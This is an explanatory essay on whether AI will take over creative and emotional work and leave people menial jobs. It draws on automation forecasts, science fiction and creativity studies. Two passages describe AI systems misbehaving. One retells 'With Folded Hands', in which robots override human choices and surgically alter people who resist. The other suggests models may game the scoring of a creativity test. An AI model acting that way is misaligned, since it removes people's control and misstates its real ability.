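# Will AI do the creative and emotional work and leave people the menial jobs? The argument, the evidence and earlier science fiction

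## The claim and its six premises

For decades, most people who wrote about automation expected machines to take over dull, repetitive work and leave art, persuasion and care to humans. Since chatbots and image generators reached the general public in 2022, many people have come to fear that AI will instead do the creative and emotional work better than people can, and that people will end up with the menial jobs.

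Creative work is paid work whose product people value for being new and good, such as stories, music, designs, ideas or proofs. Emotional work is paid work that depends on moving, comforting or winning over people, as counsellors, carers, salespeople and fundraisers do. Menial work is harder to define, because "menial" can mean low pay, little autonomy, little skill or low social standing, and a job can have one of these without the others.

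On 29 March 2024 Joanna Maciejewska, a fantasy and science fiction author in Virginia, put the fear in quotable form in a post on X. She wrote that the push to put AI into everything was going in the wrong direction. She wanted "AI to do my laundry and dishes" so that she could make art and write, and she objected that the reverse was happening. The post drew nearly 3 million views in less than a week, according to Upworthy. It probably spread because it expressed a large change of expectations in one sentence about chores everybody has. Many replies added other chores, such as floors, windows and cooking. One offered a technical explanation, that art and writing had turned out to be much easier for AI than washing dishes.

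The next day Maciejewska explained that she wanted AI to take on the tasks people hate, such as doing taxes, and was not asking for a laundry robot. Her complaint was about what developers choose to automate. Because taxes are desk work, it does not exactly match the divide between screen work and physical work. The post also did not mention anyone's job, and the laundry and dishes in it are unpaid chores at home. Much more would have to be true for the fear to apply to employment.

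### What forecasters expected before

The expectation that Maciejewska reversed had also appeared in academic research. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 US occupations, and concluded that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk. They expected three kinds of task, which they called "engineering bottlenecks", to remain hard to automate for another decade or two: perception and manipulation (for example, finding and handling irregular objects in a cluttered home), creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

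They used the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's definition of creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are novel and valuable. They thought novelty was not particularly difficult for a computer. Value was harder, because a programmer would have to state what makes a poem or a joke good clearly enough to write it into code, and people disagree about this and change their minds. On social intelligence, they noted that computers struggled to recognise emotion in real time, let alone respond to it sensibly. Chatbots also kept failing to pass as human in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest held entirely in text, largely because they lacked common sense that nobody had managed to write down.

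Both arguments assume that somebody has to spell out taste or common sense for the machine. But a language model, an AI system that writes and converses by predicting what comes next, picks up regularities of style and conversation from large amounts of text, without anyone listing them as rules. Developers then train it further on people's judgments of its answers.

Frey and Osborne combined expert opinion with statistics to estimate how automatable each occupation was. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used those labels to train a classifier that produced estimates for all 702. The classifier used nine ratings of each occupation from a US government database, including originality, persuasion, caring for others and finger dexterity.

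| Occupation | Probability of automation estimated by Frey and Osborne |
|---|---|
| Mental health counsellors | 0.5% |
| Music directors and composers | 1.5% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Fine artists | 4.2% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 69% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 71% |
| Dishwashers | 77% |
| Retail salespeople | 92% |
| Telemarketers | 99% |

The percentages are mostly a systematic version of what informed people believed in 2013, not measurements. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that the classifier's accuracy showed only that their subjective labels fitted the job ratings consistently, not that the labels were right. They had labelled housekeeping cleaners by hand as not automatable, but the classifier gave the job a 69 percent risk. They also predicted that persuading would not be automated soon, yet put telemarketers at the top of the risk list, on the view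 that the job needs little social intelligence. The jobs they rated as low risk did not include all emotional work.

Frey and Osborne concluded by advising low-skill workers to acquire creative and social skills, and from 2016 to 2018 business and policy writers turned this into standard career advice. A White House report of December 2016 said that AI still could not replicate creativity, social intelligence or human judgment. It predicted that jobs requiring these abilities or manual dexterity would thrive. Using Frey and Osborne's estimates, it calculated that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 percent of jobs paying over $40. Dennis Mortensen, whose company sold an AI scheduling assistant, promised salespeople in *Automation may take our jobs* (2017) that AI would take over their scheduling and reporting and leave them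 "the emotional and creative stuff". He advised readers to learn storytelling and selling. Bill McDermott, then head of the software company SAP, wrote in Project Syndicate in January 2018 that creativity, curiosity and emotional intelligence would "always be the province of people".

Predictions differed on some details. The World Economic Forum (2016) added "(yet)" to its statement that robots cannot be as creative as humans, and expected negotiation to become less important as machines made more of people's decisions. But its *5 things to know about the future of jobs* (2018) listed negotiation and persuasion among the human skills that would keep or gain value.

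Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, put the case most bluntly. WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018) quotes him as saying that AI cannot do creative or compassionate jobs and predicting that it would take all the jobs that need little creativity or compassion. Lee argued that AI crunches numbers on a single task with a measurable outcome, so work without a clear right answer stays with people. Asia Society's *Why a Leading AI Expert Is So Optimistic About Humanity's Future*, prompted by a talk Lee gave, comes closest to the reverse of Maciejewska's complaint. It suggests that robots could replace people who clean homes and wash dishes for a living, and reports Lee's view that elderly care would need more humans.

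Forecasters soon revised these predictions. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne recalled that they had "firmly believed" creative, social and unstructured manual tasks to be safe from automation. They conceded that AI could do many social tasks that take place remotely, and creative tasks that recombine existing ideas. They still thought that in-person relationships, conceptual leaps and manual work in messy surroundings were safe. They also suspected that language models were already close to their limit, which the three years since have not borne out. At about the same time, according to Deseret News, the consultancy McKinsey began to expect AI to match the top quarter of humans in creativity and in social and emotional reasoning 20 to 25 years earlier than it had estimated in 2017.

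### Why the roles might swap

*The Irony of Automation*, by Dror Poleg, gives an economic reason why people might be left with the menial jobs, which the failed forecast about art does not establish by itself. People expect AI to free them from busywork, but Poleg writes that software has been doing that work all along and that AI may shift it to people. Computing power and energy are scarce, so once software is the better innovator, it makes sense to spend them on innovation and leave the low-value work to people.

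This is the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 100 good designs or clean 10 rooms, and a person can produce one good design or clean one room. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to clean a room it could produce 10 designs, whereas the person could produce only one. The two therefore get more done between them if the machine designs and the person cleans.

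The argument's weak point is its assumption that machine time is scarce. If machine time becomes cheap enough to use for cleaning too, a person can charge no more for cleaning than the machine costs. Comparative advantage determines who does which work, but not whether the person's share pays a living wage. Poleg also relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier to give machines than the perception and movement any child has. Poleg therefore expects people to go on maintaining physical infrastructure and serving other people, in jobs with less meaning and less say over the work. Poleg adds, perhaps not entirely seriously, that this might be more fun than it sounds.

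### The premises

Spelled out, the fear rests on six premises.

1. AI's creative output equals or beats people's.
2. AI persuades people better than other people do.
3. AI comforts people better than other people do.
4. Buyers accept the machine's work in place of a person's.
5. Physical work stays with people.
6. Displaced workers move into that physical work, and it is menial.

The conclusion needs all six premises, but the effect of a false one depends on which it is. If one of the first three is false, the claim covers fewer jobs. For example, if AI writes and persuades well but comforts badly, the claim still applies to novelists and fundraisers but not to counsellors. If the fourth is false, people could still earn a living from the work on the list even if AI were better at all of it, because customers would pay extra for work done by a person.

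If the fifth premise fails and robots learn to clean, cook and repair at a competitive price, people are left with no work instead of menial work. That raises questions about income and purpose that have little to do with drudgery. The sixth premise can fail in two ways. Displaced writers and salespeople may retire, stay unemployed or accept less money in their own field instead of moving to physical jobs. Or they may move to physical jobs that are skilled rather than menial, such as electrical work.

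A claim that depends on six premises is less likely to be true than it seems. If each premise independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 percent (0.8 to the sixth power). The premises are not independent, though. Better language models would tend to make the first three true together, while the first would make the fifth less likely, since an AI that out-invents human engineers could also help invent the robots that take over physical work. So the fear is about the period after machines overtake people at creative and emotional work and before they overtake them at physical work, and how much it matters depends on how long that period lasts.

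It also matters whether a premise is about tasks or jobs. A task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a letter, and a job is the set of tasks one person is paid to do. Frey and Osborne's 47 percent refers to whole occupations. The White House report cites this figure alongside an estimate by OECD researchers, who looked at tasks and found only 9 percent of jobs at risk of disappearing completely. The report gives the example of a school-bus driver, who drives and also looks after children. If the bus drove itself, somebody would still have to look after the children.

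Jobs can also disappear without a machine taking over their tasks. Frey and Osborne's later paper gives the example of lamplighters, who lost their work to electric street lighting. A tool that takes over only part of a job can still hurt existing workers by letting more people do the job. The same paper compares language models to satellite navigation, which let drivers without local knowledge compete with experienced ones. When Uber entered a city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10 percent. Creative workers could likewise keep their jobs but earn less, in which case the sixth premise would be false for them.

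The first three premises are about doing something well, which is separate from experiencing it. A chatbot may find words that comfort a grieving person without feeling any grief or concern. The forecasters of 2018 tended not to separate the two. Lee (2018), in *We Are Here To Create*, pointed out that AI has no emotions or self-awareness and treated creation as something that may remain for people alone. But a machine's lack of feeling rules out compassionate work only if the work requires feeling, and experiments can test whether people are comforted. Some customers may care about the feeling for its own sake, which the fourth premise covers.

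None of the six premises covers what the work means to the person doing it. Upworthy's article on Maciejewska also quotes the songwriter Nick Cave, who thinks a songwriter learns something new about himself from a good song he has written. Cave would not get that from a machine's songs, even if they were better and listeners preferred them.

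## Science fiction in which machines work and people create and feel

Decades before Frey and Osborne, playwrights and novelists divided work between people and machines in much the same way. In the usual version, robots clean, build, type and fight, and people keep art, love and grief. The best-known works divide things less neatly, and few show people using their freedom to make art.

### A worker with no use for a violin

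The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in *R.U.R.* (1921), a play about a factory that makes artificial workers. The factory mixes their flesh in vats and assembles the parts like cars. Harry Domin, the director, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that the engineer who invented robots noticed that a person feels happiness, plays the violin and likes to go for a walk, none of which helps with weaving or adding up. The engineer left these extras out of the worker, as one would leave tassels off a petrol engine. Domin thinks the best worker is the cheapest, meaning the one with the fewest needs.

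The violin is also in the Czech text of *R.U.R.* In the English stage version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), it becomes a piano. In all three texts, music is among the first things a worker can do without.

The robots sweep streets and lay bricks, but they also staff the accounts department, and Domin's typist, Sulla, can open a business letter in four languages. Domin says that a robot can repeat a twenty-volume encyclopedia word for word but never thinks of anything new, and adds that robots would make very good university lecturers. Čapek therefore divided work into routine and inventive rather than physical and mental, and gave most office work to the machines. One chore, cooking for their guest, stays with the managers because the robots have no sense of taste.

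Domin promises that within ten years robots will make so much that everything will be free. He says nobody will have a job, and people will do only what they want and perfect themselves. Alquist, the head of construction, replies that there was some dignity in working and getting tired.

Ten years later Alquist calls the result a curse. People stuff themselves without needing to stand up, and women have stopped having children. He calms his own nerves by putting on overalls and laying bricks. The managers have not perfected themselves either. The bookshelf in Domin's office holds bottles of wine and spirits instead of books. In the 1923 version, as rebel robots surround the house, Helena plays Rachmaninoff in the next room and the business manager mutters the company's accounts. Hallemeier, who runs the robots' psychological training, says they should have taken up music earlier and asks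 what enjoyment they ever had.

The robots then kill everyone except Alquist. In the 1923 version their leader, Radius, spares him because he works with his hands as robots do, and orders him to build for them. So the play that gave robots their name comes close to the modern fear, since the last man alive does manual labour for machines. A year later the robots are producing more goods than they can store, but they are wearing out and cannot make new robots because Helena has burned the formula. They have taken Alquist off building work and put him in a laboratory to rediscover it, but he cannot, because he is only a builder.

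### People with nothing left to do

People waste their leisure in *R.U.R.*, but in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) they are not allowed to refuse it. Underhill, a small-town shopkeeper, sells simple robots that do menial chores. His new competitors are the humanoids, sleek black robots built to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They work for free, replace police officers and bank tellers, and soon put Underhill out of business.

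Almost everything people do carries some risk, so the humanoids supervise every human action and forbid the dangerous ones. They operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy. Sledge, who invented the humanoids and now wants to stop them, has no memory of his former life after such an operation and says he is content. Underhill ends the story sitting with his hands folded. Devoting his life to art would not free him, because he would still need the humanoids' permission for whatever he did, and they would change his feelings if he minded.

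According to Tangent Online's *Dimension X — "With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson*, the anthologist Martin H. Greenberg thought the story reflected Williamson's long interest in freedom and social control. Williamson himself gave a more personal source for the story in a 1991 interview. He had spent his first years on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother was frightened of the surroundings and kept him in his crib for too long. He felt trapped by people he could not hate because he loved them.

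In Frederik Pohl's comic story "The Midas Plague" (1954), robots make far more goods than people want, and the authorities require people to use them up. The poor have to live in large houses and consume huge quotas of food, clothes and entertainment, while the rich are allowed small homes, few possessions and more work. Morey Fry, who is poor, marries a woman from a richer family who cannot stand having to consume so much. He sets his household robots to wear out the goods for him. He expects to be punished, but the authorities adopt his idea everywhere.

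Morey designs gambling machines for a living, so invention is still human work in Pohl's future, and people want more of that work than they can get. In both stories machines do the laundry and the dishes, as Maciejewska wished, but neither Underhill nor Morey gets to spend the time saved on art.

### Machines that lack feeling

Other writers were more interested in what robots would lack than in what they would do for people. In Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), nuclear war has covered the Earth in radioactive dust, and anyone who emigrates to Mars receives an android servant. Androids look human, and some are cleverer than most people. Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter in San Francisco, has to identify the ones that have escaped to Earth before he is allowed to kill them.

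Deckard uses the Voigt-Kampff test, in which he describes situations, many involving harm to animals, while instruments record the blush in the subject's cheeks and the tension in the eye muscles. An android can say that it is shocked, but its body reacts too late or not at all. The test therefore separates expressed empathy (words and acts that convey understanding and care) from felt empathy (actually sharing or caring about another's feelings). Dick's androids can often express empathy, so the police look only for felt empathy.

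Data, the android officer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), lacks feeling but makes art. In the episode "The Ensigns of Command" (1989), he warns his captain, Jean-Luc Picard, that the other members of his string quartet find his violin playing technically good but without soul. Picard listens to a recording and finds it beautiful. Data objects that he was only imitating two famous violinists. Picard replies that the two have very different styles and that Data chose and combined them, and Data accepts that he may have learned to be creative. In "Schisms" (1992), Data reads the crew an ode to his cat, written in careful metre and full of zoological terms, and they struggle to stay awake.

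The two episodes differ on whether a lack of emotion makes art worse. The other musicians and the audience for the poem can hear that something is missing, but Picard cannot. But all of them know that Data is an android, so testing whether the lack of emotion is audible would require playing the recording to listeners who did not know who was playing.

The film *I, Robot* (2004), which borrows its title and some ideas from Isaac Asimov, is set in Chicago in 2035, where robots deliver parcels, collect rubbish and walk dogs. Del Spooner, a detective, suspects a robot named Sonny of killing a scientist. While interrogating Sonny, he asks whether a robot can write a symphony or turn a canvas into a masterpiece. Sonny asks whether Spooner can. Sonny's reply is good because Spooner is comparing a robot with the greatest artists, and nearly everyone fails that comparison. For employment, the relevant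 comparison is with people who write advertising music or illustrate packaging for a living.

Spooner has another reason to distrust robots. After a car crash, a robot pulled him out of the water and left a twelve-year-old girl to drown, because it had calculated that he was more likely to survive. He thinks a person would have known to save the girl. His complaint is about judgment, and programmers could in principle have made the robot prioritize children without making it feel anything.

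The 2016 short film *B.E.N. Bionically Engineered Nursing*, which the anthropologist Tiff Graham describes in *Work in the Future*, applies the same idea to nursing. A puffy white robot looks after an elderly woman called Claudine at home. It prepares her meals, gives her medicine and dances to amuse her. One morning she lies in bed staring ahead, possibly thinking of the man in the photograph on her nightstand, while the robot keeps repeating that it is there to help her get up. At breakfast she tells it that she had needed a quiet moment. The film ends with the message that "only human beings can help in fighting loneliness."

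The Society of Saint-Vincent-de-Paul, a Catholic charity, sponsored the film, so the conclusion also supports the charity's work. The scene shows only that the robot fails because it does not notice that Claudine wants to be left alone. A machine that noticed and kept quiet would have given her what she asked for, whether or not it felt anything. Graham calls the message a view of its time and notes that hospitals and home-care services have since brought in robots, some for emotional support.

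### How well the division holds

The table compares these seven works with Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), in which a household robot turns out to have a gift for carving wood.

| Work | Who does the menial work | Who makes art | Who feels | What becomes of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Robots | Hardly anyone | People, and later some robots | Robots kill all but one |
| "With Folded Hands" | Robots | Nobody, unless the humanoids permit it | People, until surgery makes them content | Idle and supervised |
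| "The Midas Plague" | Robots | People, who design amusements | People | Forced to consume |
| *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* | Androids on Mars, some people on Earth | People and an android singer | Most people, and androids much less | Many emigrate and the rest live in the dust |
| *Star Trek: The Next Generation* | Mostly machines | People and Data | People, and Data only in a later film | They explore and study, with no need of wages |
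| *I, Robot* | Robots | People, though Sonny draws | People and Sonny | They briefly lose control to machines |
| *B.E.N.* | A robot | The robot dances | People | Well fed but lonely |
| "The Bicentennial Man" | Robots | A robot | People and, by his own account, the robot | Life goes on, and they accept the robot as human |

The writers agree most about menial work. They agree much less about art, and about half of them let a machine acquire feelings.

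In *R.U.R.* the robots begin to change when Helena persuades Gall, one of the scientists, to make some of them more like people. One of these, Radius, hates his makers. Another, also called Helena, admires the sunrise, plays with puppies and falls in love with the robot Primus. When Alquist proposes to dissect one of the couple, each offers to die in the other's place, and he sends them off together as a new Adam and Eve. Gall had thought the robot Helena useless, and she says herself that she is no good for any work. Čapek gives her feelings but no job, so even this ending partly fits Domin's rule that feeling gets in the way of labour.

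Asimov broke the rule more thoroughly in "The Bicentennial Man". Its robot, Andrew, works as a butler and maid for the Martin family and carves a wooden pendant for the younger daughter. His owner, impressed, sells Andrew's later carvings and puts half the money in an account for him. Andrew says that "enjoy" seems to be the right word for what he experiences when he carves. The manufacturer attributes the talent to a lucky accident in Andrew's brain and designs later robots more narrowly to prevent a repeat. Andrew goes on to buy his freedom, write a history of robots and design artificial organs. The law recognises him as a man only after he has his brain altered so that he will die.

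Asimov still treated art as a mark of humanity, since carving is Andrew's first step towards becoming a man. But Andrew is one exceptional robot, and Asimov showed little interest in the human woodcarvers who would have to compete with him, or in what would happen to them if every household robot could carve as well.

Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* comes closer to the present fear that machines will do the creative work and leave people the menial jobs. Luba Luft, an android hunted by the bounty hunter Rick Deckard, sings Mozart at the San Francisco opera, and Deckard thinks her voice equals the best in his collection of old recordings. John Isidore, whom the authorities have classed as mentally deficient, drives a truck for a firm that repairs artificial animals. A machine therefore has a career in art while a person does a low-status job, although the machine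 did not push him into it. Isidore is stuck on Earth because the authorities will not let people with his classification emigrate.

Dick also cast doubt on whether empathy separates people from androids. Phil Resch, another bounty hunter, kills androids so readily that Deckard suspects he is one, but the test shows that he is human. The police worry that some psychiatric patients with weak emotional responses would fail the test. Deckard and his wife also own a device on which they can dial the mood they want.

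A more recent film, *The Chef* (2021), starts from the traditional claim and then undermines it. In Graham's account, an older cook named Pu tells a robot trainee that Chinese cooking is a feeling, not a science. He assures his human assistant that hard work will protect him from being replaced. But the robot proves more reliable and curious than the assistant, and Pu grows fond of it. Protesters, including the assistant, destroy the robot.

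### Why writers gave machines the drudgery

One reason is that robots began as a way of writing about workers. The Czech word *robota* means drudgery or servitude, and a *robotnik* is a peasant or serf, as Dennis Jerz explains on Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* page. Čapek's brother Josef suggested the name. In the play, Domin makes female robots, although sex means nothing to them, because customers are used to women working as housemaids, shop assistants and typists. In the 1923 version he says that he wanted to turn mankind into an aristocracy "nourished by millions of mechanical slaves".

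Later writers made the comparison with slavery openly. A writer who wants robots to stand for exploited workers has to give them the jobs that exploited workers do. In Dick's novel, a television advertisement promises emigrants that android servants will bring back the life of the American South before the Civil War. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Measure of a Man" (1989), a scientist wants to take the android Data apart and build many copies of him. Guinan, who runs the ship's bar, reminds Picard that many societies have kept disposable people to do the dirty work, and Picard realizes that she means slavery.

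Writers also used robots to ask what makes someone human. When George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of *R.U.R.* in London, Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to his robots and said he was "much more interested in men" (quoted by Seton Hill University). Dick's androids came from research into Nazi Germany. He recalled reading the diary of an SS man in Poland who complained that the cries of starving children kept him awake. Dick concluded that someone could have a human body and still lack what mattered most. His androids had to be cold to make that point, whatever real machines might be like.

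The needs of a plot probably played a part too, although this is inferred from the stories, not from anything their writers said. A machine without feelings can long for them, as Data does, hide their absence from a detective, or acquire them and then love or rebel. A robot that comforts people well from the first page allows none of these plots, although other writers have found different ones in machines that write, console or give orders.

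Finally, writers extrapolated from the machines their audiences knew. In 1921, many machines did repetitive work, but none could hold a conversation. Domin compares his robots to petrol engines and their manufacture to a car assembly line.

None of these reasons concerns which abilities are hardest to build, so although the stories match later forecasts that art and care would stay with people, they add little support to them. The stories also leave out the difficulty of handling objects, which has since delayed household robots. Čapek's robots cook badly because they cannot taste the food, but nobody in the play is surprised that they can handle the pans.

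## Creativity in producing ideas and solving problems

Like Boden, psychologists usually define creativity as a combination of novelty and value. A random string of letters is new but not useful, and a photocopied recipe is useful but not new, so neither is creative. The premise that AI's creative output equals or beats people's therefore concerns both qualities, but some of the best-known tests measure only novelty.

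### Tests of divergent thinking

The Alternative Uses Task measures divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. People have a fixed time to list uses for a common object such as a brick. Scorers count the uses and the categories they fall into, and judge how detailed and original the answers are. Grinding up a brick for paint would score higher for originality than using it to prop a door open.

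In the Divergent Association Task, test-takers try to name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Software scores the list by representing each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects the contexts in which the word appears. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors point in similar directions. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The score is the average distance over all pairs of words.

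Suppose a list contains only "cat", "dog" and "thimble". With invented distances of 0.2 between "cat" and "dog" and 0.8 from each of them to "thimble", the score is the average, (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.6. Replacing "dog" with "treaty", at invented distances of 0.9 from "cat" and 1.0 from "thimble", raises the score to (0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0) ÷ 3 = 0.9. The score does not measure whether anyone could do anything with the words.

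In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023), GPT-4 outscored 96 percent of people on this test, and the older GPT-3.5 also scored above average. Psychologists use such tests because people who do well on them tend to be more creative in real life, but that link may not hold for machines. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) compares language models with two programs that nobody would call creative. One draws random words from a dictionary database, and the other exploits how the test is scored. A language model whose training data included descriptions of the test may be exploiting the scoring in a similar way.

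Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, designed a word test that was less likely to have appeared in models' training data. Test-takers write a chain of 20 associated words from a given starting word, and the score reflects how far apart the words are in meaning. Leading models did about as well as a representative sample of American adults, but professional actors did better than both. People's scores ranged from 0.346 to 0.850 and models' from 0.689 to 0.825, so the models were much more consistent. Models' rankings on the test agreed fairly well with public votes on their creative writing (a correlation of 0.74), which suggests that the test measures something beyond skill at word games.

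Those models date from 2025 or earlier. The October 2026 version of *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Its tasks include finding a surprising chain of links between two unrelated things. One model linked radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", its subject Vincent van Gogh and his painting *The Starry Night*. As a group, the 75 people who attempted the same tasks scored below nearly every model, but this doesn't show whether the most creative individuals are still ahead.

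Results on the Alternative Uses Task have varied more. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, reviewed earlier comparisons and added their own, shown in the last row of this table.

| People | AI system | Whose ideas were more original |
|---|---|---|
| 42 psychology students | GPT-3 | People's |
| 100 paid online participants | Six chatbots, including GPT-4 | Equal, though 9% of people beat the chatbots |
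| 256 paid online participants | Three chatbots, including GPT-4 | The chatbots' on average, but the best people equalled or beat them |
| 151 paid online participants | GPT-4 | GPT-4's |
| 81 psychology students | ChatGPT-4o | Above the less creative students, below the more creative ones |

The studies disagree partly because they tested systems of different ages. GPT-3 scored lower than people, but its successors mostly did not. The human participants also differed between studies. Some samples were small, and students and paid volunteers have little reason to try hard when asked to list uses for a brick. The results also depend on whether a study compares averages or the best performers. ChatGPT-4o's scores clustered around the human average, while some students scored very high or very low.

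### Solving practical problems

Ratings of solutions to practical problems are more relevant to work than tests that ask people to list uses for a brick. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave six problems to 114 human teams and to teams of AI agents that discussed and revised one another's proposals. Two problems were social (plastic waste and educational inequality), two came from business (supply chains and staff turnover), and two were fanciful. Five people rated each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score.

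| Measure | AI teams | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 4,541 | 341 |
| Average novelty | 0.532 | 0.309 |
| Average usefulness | 0.583 | 0.569 |
| Average creativity | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| Score that the top 5% of ideas exceeded | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Best idea | 0.77 | 0.48 |

On average, the AI ideas scored 1.50 standard deviations higher for creativity than the human ideas. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the average AI idea scores higher than about 93 percent of the human ones. Nearly all of the gap comes from novelty, as the AI and human ideas were about equally useful.

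Multiplying the ratings also gives lower scores to ideas that are strong on only one quality. If novelty and usefulness were unrelated among the human ideas, their average creativity would be about 0.309 × 0.569 = 0.176. The actual average was 0.151, because people's more novel ideas tended to be less useful. The same calculation for the AI teams gives 0.310, closer to their actual 0.297, so the trade-off between novelty and usefulness was weaker in their ideas. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them still gives a gap of 1.37 standard deviations.

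The best AI idea scored about 58 percent higher than the best human idea, but the AI teams had 13 times as many attempts, and more attempts usually produce a better best result. AI also did better on the thresholds for the top 5 percent, which do not have this problem. For a company that needs one good idea, though, the number of attempts is an advantage, because a machine can produce thousands of ideas cheaply.

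Single AI agents averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, already well above the human teams, so teamwork was not the main reason for the lead. Discussion raised the score of GPT-4.1 teams from 0.212 to 0.308 when they repeatedly proposed new ideas and compared them with old ones. It made little difference to o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. Increasing teams from three members to six improved neither the human nor the AI results.

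The raters judged the proposals without seeing them carried out. A plan for reducing plastic waste can look useful and still fail, and someone who has worked in recycling might notice problems that a rater would miss. Hu and colleagues therefore give strong evidence about producing promising proposals, but that is only part of most creative jobs.

Studies that use AI to rate ideas need to be read with more caution. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how three trained people and six language models rated the same 1,103 ideas. The average human and AI ratings correlated at 0.50, so the AI ratings account for only about a quarter of the variation in the human ones. The models gave most weight to novelty and largely ignored brand, fashion and mass-market appeal, which influence people's ratings. An AI judge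 could therefore overrate a strange idea that customers would not find especially creative.

### Why similar ideas can be a problem

A customer's willingness to buy is a more commercial measure of value. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared 200 product ideas from MBA students in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4 in 2023. All were for physical products that college students could buy for $50 or less. GPT-4 produced half of its ideas from the same instructions as the students, and the other half after also seeing six successful examples from earlier classes. Young Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product.

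The average purchase likelihood was 40.4 percent for the students' ideas, 46.4 percent for GPT-4's ideas when it was given no examples and 49.3 percent when it was given some. Only 5 of the 40 best ideas came from students. To test whether GPT-4's ideas scored higher because their sales pitches were better written, the researchers had an AI rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style. The rewritten ideas did no better than the originals, so the advantage probably came from the ideas themselves.

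But the students' ideas were slightly more novel, at 40.6 percent against 36 to 37 percent for GPT-4. This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, whose AI teams scored higher on novelty. However, the systems and tasks were different. Hu and colleagues used newer models on broad problems, and some of their discussion formats pushed the agents towards novelty. Terwiesch and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 to be original, and their raters compared cheap products with others already on sale.

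GPT-4's ideas were also more alike than the students' ideas. The researchers turned each full description into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, where 1 means the same and values near 0 mean unrelated. An adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop stand would score high, but a strap for carrying a water bottle would score low against either. The average similarity was 0.221 among the students' ideas and 0.414 among the ideas GPT-4 produced without being shown examples. At least 80 percent of the gap remained after everything was rewritten in a uniform style, so most of it was not due to phrasing. AI-generated ideas were also more alike than people's in all the earlier data that the researchers reanalysed, though the difference was small for GPT-3 (0.190 against 0.172).

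This sameness can hurt a market even if each idea is good. Suppose ten firms each need a new product, and any idea has a 10 percent chance of becoming a hit. With ten unrelated ideas, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If AI raises an idea's chance to 15 percent but gives all ten firms the same idea, the chance of any hit is only 15 percent, and the firms would have to share customers. Real AI ideas overlap less than this, so the loss would be smaller, but no firm would notice it by looking at its own idea.

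GPT-4o's ideas were much more alike when Terwiesch and colleagues had it produce one idea in each of many independent conversations than when they had it produce long lists. A market in which many people each ask the same chatbot for one suggestion is therefore likely to end up with similar ideas. More varied instructions make the ideas more varied, for example telling the model to think as a nursing student on night shifts or to design something that folds flat to fit in an envelope.

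Newer models generally do better too, although o3-mini kept proposing desk organisers. On a scale where higher means more varied, the students' ideas scored 0.773, the original GPT-4's 0.585 and the later GPT-4 Turbo's 0.756. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, which is statistically indistinguishable from the students' score. Mixing models may not fix the lack of variety everywhere. Schapiro and colleagues found that one in five concepts that models invented reused properties from another model's invention for the same item. Reuse was 2.3 times as likely between models from the same company.

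Only some of the extra variety in people's ideas was useful. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less likely customers were to buy the product. Each group had the same number of ideas that scored above the midpoint on both novelty and purchase likelihood. Firms still have a reason to ask people for ideas, because AI's ideas are more alike and miss some that people think of. But many of the ideas AI misses are poor, and firms can also get more variety from AI.

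### Combining, exploring and transforming

A deeper objection is that language models learn from what people have already written, so they can only rearrange it. Boden divides creativity into three kinds, which helps show what this would rule out. Combining means putting familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploring means finding something new within the rules of an existing style or field, as a composer does by writing another fugue. Transforming means changing the rules, which allows ideas that made no sense before. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and obtained new geometries.

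On Boden's account, a machine that only combines ideas can be creative, and people also make many of their inventions this way. A combination's creativity depends on how distant the ideas are and whether the result works. In the study by Schapiro and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 received the concepts "blue whale" and "mattress". It matched the barnacles on the whale's skin with the dust mites in the mattress cover, and since a vacuum cleaner removes mites, it proposed a drone that grooms whales. The drone has little practical use, but the idea applies a solution from one field to another, as many useful inventions do. Blending two things into a concept with features of its own was hardest for both people and models.

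### Open problems in mathematics

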